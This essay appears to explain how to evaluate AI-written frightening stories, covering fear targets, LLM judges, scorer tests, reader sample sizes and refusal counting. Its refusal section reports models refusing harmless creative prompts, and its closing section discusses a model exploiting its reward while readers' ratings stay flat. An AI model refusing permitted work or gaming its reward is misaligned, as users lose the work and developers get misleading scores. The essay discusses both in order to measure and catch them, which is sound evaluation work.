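*Adrenaline junkies and white-knucklers* (2019) describes a study in which researchers invited 280 visitors to a haunted house to focus on either maximising or minimising their fear. The maximisers reported more fear, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. If more fear were always better, the minimisers should have been less satisfied. This fits the other haunted-house finding that enjoyment peaks below the highest level of fear. The minimisers might still have enjoyed a milder house less, since part of their fun may have been coping with a frightening one.

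To score a story against a requested level, a developer can take the gap between each reader's rating and the target, square it and average the results. That average has two parts:

average squared gap = (mean rating − target)² + (standard deviation)²

Suppose the user asks for a 5 out of 9. The lighthouse story, which everyone rates 5, has a mean squared error of 0. The doll story, which half the readers rate 1 and the other half 9, has a mean squared error of 16. A developer who averaged the ratings before comparing them with the target would find no error in either story, even though no reader rated the doll story 5.

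Matching a requested level of fear is difficult because one person may rate a story 5 and another may rate the same story 7. Asking the model for a story "about as frightening as this one" may work better than asking for a number.

### Following a requested shape

Models can already follow a requested emotional arc, at least in their wording. *Steering Emotional Dynamics for Art Therapy* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called EC-Script. The user supplies a premise and picks one of six emotional arcs. In one horror example, a sceptic on a ghost-hunting show sees something he can't explain, and the arc is "Oedipus", in which fortunes fall, rise and fall again. The system plans the stages of the arc, sets numerical targets for the emotions in each scene, and writes the scenes.

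When GPT-4.1 wrote the scripts, an LLM judge gave EC-Script 91.1 out of 100 for following the requested arc, against 75.5 for the best of three rival methods. That rival scored higher for coherence, at 74.0 against 68.7. Wang and colleagues also measured the arc by rating how positive or negative each word is and tracking the average through the script. Both the forewarned and plain versions of Joan's evening would look calm on that measure, so it can't show whether a reader's fear followed the requested arc.

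### Writing towards the reader's next response

*Steering Readerly Dynamics* comes closer, because its targets are estimates of what a reader feels. Researchers from Rutgers University and Netflix built the system in two versions, one for suspense and one for humour. The suspense version works like this:

1. The study's LLM judge scores the suspense of human-written stories after each segment, from 0 to 100.
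2. The researchers train a smaller model on those scores. Given an unfinished story and its current score, it predicts the score after the next segment.
3. A writing model receives that prediction as a target and drafts the next segment six times.
4. The judge scores the six drafts, and the program keeps the one closest to the target.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the story ends.

Suppose the target for the next part of Joan's evening is 40, and the drafts score 22, 38, 47, 61, 70 and 84. The program keeps the draft that scored 38 because it is closest to the target. A system that maximised suspense would keep the one that scored 84, and would choose the highest-scoring draft at every later step too.

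The comedy examples show what goes wrong without a target. A plain model put a punchline in nearly every segment, while human comedians alternated between setups and punchlines. In one routine about school maths, the comedian spends a whole segment on setup, while the plain model has already joked about a child's working turning into a map to Mars. Rewarding the funniest segment each time would encourage constant punchlines, the comic equivalent of constant peril.

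The researchers gave each method the opening of a human-written story and had it write ten continuations. They measured error as the average gap, in points, between the human story's scores and those of the closest continuation. Another LLM judge rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Material and writing model | Error, plain | Error, guided | Reduction | Coherence, plain | Coherence, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
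| Suspense, GPT-5.5 | 7.34 | 6.31 | 14% | 4.56 | 4.53 |
| Suspense, Qwen3.5-27B | 8.30 | 7.32 | 12% | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| Humour, GPT-5.5 | 14.94 | 9.73 | 35% | 4.53 | 4.55 |
| Humour, Qwen3.5-27B | 8.97 | 6.98 | 22% | 3.68 | 3.59 |

The first measure counts only the closest of ten stories, while a user would receive just one, but a second measure that takes all ten into account improved by similar amounts. Coherence fell slightly, and more for Qwen than for GPT-5.5. Training Qwen directly on the human stories reduced its suspense error further, to 5.50, but its coherence fell to 3.34. In comedy, the same training cut coherence from 3.68 to 2.59.

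### Would readers notice the difference?

The same judge supplied the training scores, picked the drafts and measured the results, so some improvement was likely even if readers felt no difference. In a separate comparison with GPT-5.5, keeping whichever of six drafts scored closest to the target cut the suspense error from 7.32 to 6.51, even though the writer wasn't told the target. Telling the writer the target as well cut the error to 6.14, but that further drop could be due to chance. Much of the benefit for suspense therefore came from using the judge to select drafts. Giving the writer a target did clearly help with humour.

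The researchers checked the judge against people. Participants read a human-written continuation and two generated ones, then chose the generated one whose suspense was closer to the original's. The judge agreed with the majority of five people in 94 of 114 comparisons, or 82.5 percent. For humour, agreement was 72.2 percent. But the researchers had picked pairs that the judge scored more than 20 points apart, which should be easier to judge. The judge's scores are less reliable when the gap is smaller, especially under 10 points.

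Suspense improved by only about one point. The improvement could still be real, because averaging over 220 test stories removes a lot of random error, though it doesn't remove any consistent bias in the judge.

Ten people also rated stories for eight of the suspense openings. On their nine-point scale, the guided stories were slightly further from the human originals than the plain ones (1.10 points against 0.92), a difference well within chance. The guided comedy stories were closer to the originals than the plain ones (0.95 against 1.44), but that difference wasn't significant either. Eight openings are too few to settle the matter. Given how much the suspense results varied, confirming a 14 percent reduction would take around 130 openings.

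The material is also very different from horror. The suspense stories were mostly fables of 200 to 1,000 words, such as one about an eagle and a sparrow racing to fly highest. The models wrote short summaries of events instead of full prose. A ghost story that depends on what the narrator lingers over would lose most of its effect as a short summary.

The targets are based on what past stories usually did. A tiny model given only the earlier scores and the story's length predicted the next score almost as well as the trained model (an error of 3.01 points against 2.49, counting the best of ten guesses). Steering towards such predictions should prevent non-stop peril, but it could also pull an unusual story back towards the typical curve.

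A developer could replace the predictions with a curve the user requests. The system seems flexible enough for this. It wrote three versions of a story from one opening, in which some toys worry about a worm who hasn't waved to them, and all three end with the worm safe. By the judge's scores, one version peaks right after the opening and another just before the end, but nobody has reported whether readers felt those peaks.

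If a user asks for a certain level of fear, or a certain pattern of rising and falling fear, the model should try to match it. If the user just asks for something frightening, a sensible aim is strong fear in a story that people still enjoy and want to finish. Either way, the developer needs to test the story on readers to find out whether the model succeeded.

### An evaluation for "write a frightening short story"

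Nobody seems to have published a tested evaluation for this request. The design below is based on the available evidence, but its parts have never been tried together.

The developer first writes down who the story is for and how it should affect them. For example, the goal might be for adults who already enjoy ghost stories to rate a 1,000-word story at least 6 out of 9 for fear on average, with no more disgust and no less enjoyment than the current model's stories produce. Setting the goal in advance stops the developer from finding that the new model's stories are merely more disgusting and then deciding that disgust was the goal. It doesn't help if the goal was wrong or if another audience wants something else, so the developer also needs to report results by audience.

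### Testing the scorer on altered stories

If an automatic scorer will help to choose stories, the developer should test it on stories altered in known ways. Suppose the forewarned version of Joan's evening continues until she climbs to the attic, finds nobody there, and the narrator adds a last line: "The man had left at five, before Joan came home." A developer could make two altered versions:

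- **Added gore.** Joan cuts her thumb on a broken glass while washing up, and two sentences dwell on the flap of skin and the red water. Her danger from the man is the same.
- **Secret revealed early.** The last line moves to just after the man sits down on the attic stairs. Every word is the same, but readers now know that the house is empty.

| Version | Readers' expected suspense | Readers' expected disgust | Warning sign in the scorer |
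|---|---|---|---|
| Original | High | Low | |
| Added gore | About the same | Higher | Suspense score rises |
| Secret revealed early | Lower | Low | Suspense score doesn't fall |

Readers have to confirm the expected pattern before anyone uses it to fail a scorer. If they find the cut thumb ominous, a scorer that gives it extra points is right. Telling readers more can raise suspense as well as lower it, since the sentence about the man sitting down is an early reveal. In the liver-transplant experiment, giving away the ending reduced suspense in the long version of the story but not in the short one.

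One story isn't enough to test a scorer. With 30 pairs, each made up of an original story and its early-reveal version, a scorer guessing at random would rate the original higher in 21 or more pairs only about 2 percent of the time.

This test should catch scorers that reward blood or ignore the order in which readers learn things. It won't catch a scorer that measures some other effect of withholding information. The 100-Endings metric might well pass, because a model could guess the ending once the narrator had revealed it. Yet Sui and colleagues warned their human raters, in the instructions for tension, that "a boring story can still hold tension". The test also can't cover new tricks that a model may learn in training, even if the developer adds penalties along the way.

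### What to ask readers

New readers, who don't know which model wrote which story, then rate fear, suspense, disgust and enjoyment on separate scales. About two-thirds of the way through each story, they also say how much they want to continue, so the ending can't affect their answer.

Readers' answers are more useful together than separately. If fear and disgust both rise while enjoyment and the wish to continue fall, the model has probably escalated too far. If readers enjoy a frightening story but don't much want to continue, the plot may have run out of open questions before the end.

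These ratings can expose cheap escalation, but not distress that begins after the questionnaire or a reader who clicked through without paying attention.

### How many readers

By the earlier rule of thumb, 16 / d², an 80 percent chance of detecting a half-point difference takes about 256 readers per version if ratings have a standard deviation of 2. Without the rounding, the figure is 251, which makes 502 people in all if different people read each model's stories. Having each person read a story from both models takes fewer, because it cancels out some of the difference between people who rate everything high and people who rate everything low. If r is the correlation between a person's two ratings, then

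readers in total = 251 × (1 − r)

About 126 readers are enough if the correlation is 0.5, and about 201 if it is 0.2. The two stories should come from different prompts so that the first doesn't spoil the second, and half the readers should read each model's story first.

These figures assume that every rating is independent, which isn't true if several people read the same story. Suppose five people read each story, and a fifth of the variation in ratings comes from some stories being scarier than others. The first design then needs 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8, times as many readers, about 450 per version. Since models write stories for almost nothing, the most efficient plan is to give every reader a different one. But then nobody can see whether a particular story divides its readers, so a few stories should still go to a larger group.

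A developer who asks which of two stories was scarier needs a different formula. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives

votes needed ≈ 2.63 / δ²

for a 90 percent chance of detecting a difference, where δ is how far the true share of votes is from one half. If 60 percent of people would choose the new model's story, that comes to 263 votes. If only 55 percent would, it comes to 1,052. Lee argues that when a comparison finds no winner, the usual reason is too few votes, not two equally good models.

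Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 votes, but a pilot that small gives an imprecise estimate. In Lee's example, one model wins 56 percent of 50 votes, which is compatible with a true share from about 42 to 70 percent. It is safer to plan for the smallest difference that would matter.

A large enough sample helps researchers avoid mistaking a chance result for progress or missing a real improvement, but it doesn't correct the bias of a panel made up of people who love gore.

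### Counting refusals

Models sometimes refuse harmless creative requests. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026), a test of AI tools for interactive stories, reports that GPT Image 2 wouldn't draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital. Claude Fable 5 repeatedly refused four prompts after its safety filter wrongly classed them as dangerous cyber content. Some other refusals disappeared when the researchers tried again or explained that the content was fictional. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, declined to rate two results, so the researchers kept an earlier model's ratings for those.

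Benchmarks need a rule for scoring missing answers. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, human markers gave zero to all 41 blank responses. A benchmark can also leave missing answers out of the average. The choice can change which model ranks first. Suppose model A refuses 13 of 100 horror prompts and averages 6.0 for fear on the other 87, while model B answers all 100 and averages 5.6. Leaving out the refusals puts A ahead. Giving each refusal the lowest rating, 1, lowers A's average to 5.35 and puts B ahead.

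Neither number is a fair summary. Counting a refusal as a story that frightened no one is misleading because there was no story, but leaving it out ignores that the user got nothing. The refused prompts may also have been the darkest, so leaving them out could mean comparing A's ratings on milder prompts with B's ratings on all of them. The developer should publish the refusal rate separately and compare fear ratings on the 87 prompts that both models answered. Every model should also get the same number of attempts and the same wording, because otherwise the tester's persistence with one model will be mistaken for that model's ability.

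Counting refusals shows when a model scores well by avoiding difficult requests, but only the readers' fear ratings will show when a model accepts a request for horror and writes something cosy.

### Keeping a panel out of training

Developers should keep some readers' ratings out of the training data and never use them to choose drafts. If a model learns to exploit its reward, developers can then see that the reward is rising while these readers' fear or enjoyment isn't. The panel of readers should also occasionally compare several stories by the same model to catch repetition.

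A developer can overuse the panel's ratings even without training on them. With 251 readers per version, chance alone typically shifts an average by about 0.13 points. If ten versions of a model are equally frightening, the one that gets the top score will still look about 0.2 points better than average. A developer who keeps choosing the panel's favourite will accumulate these lucky results along with any real gains. The developer should therefore test the winning version with new prompts and a second group of readers before announcing that it is scarier.
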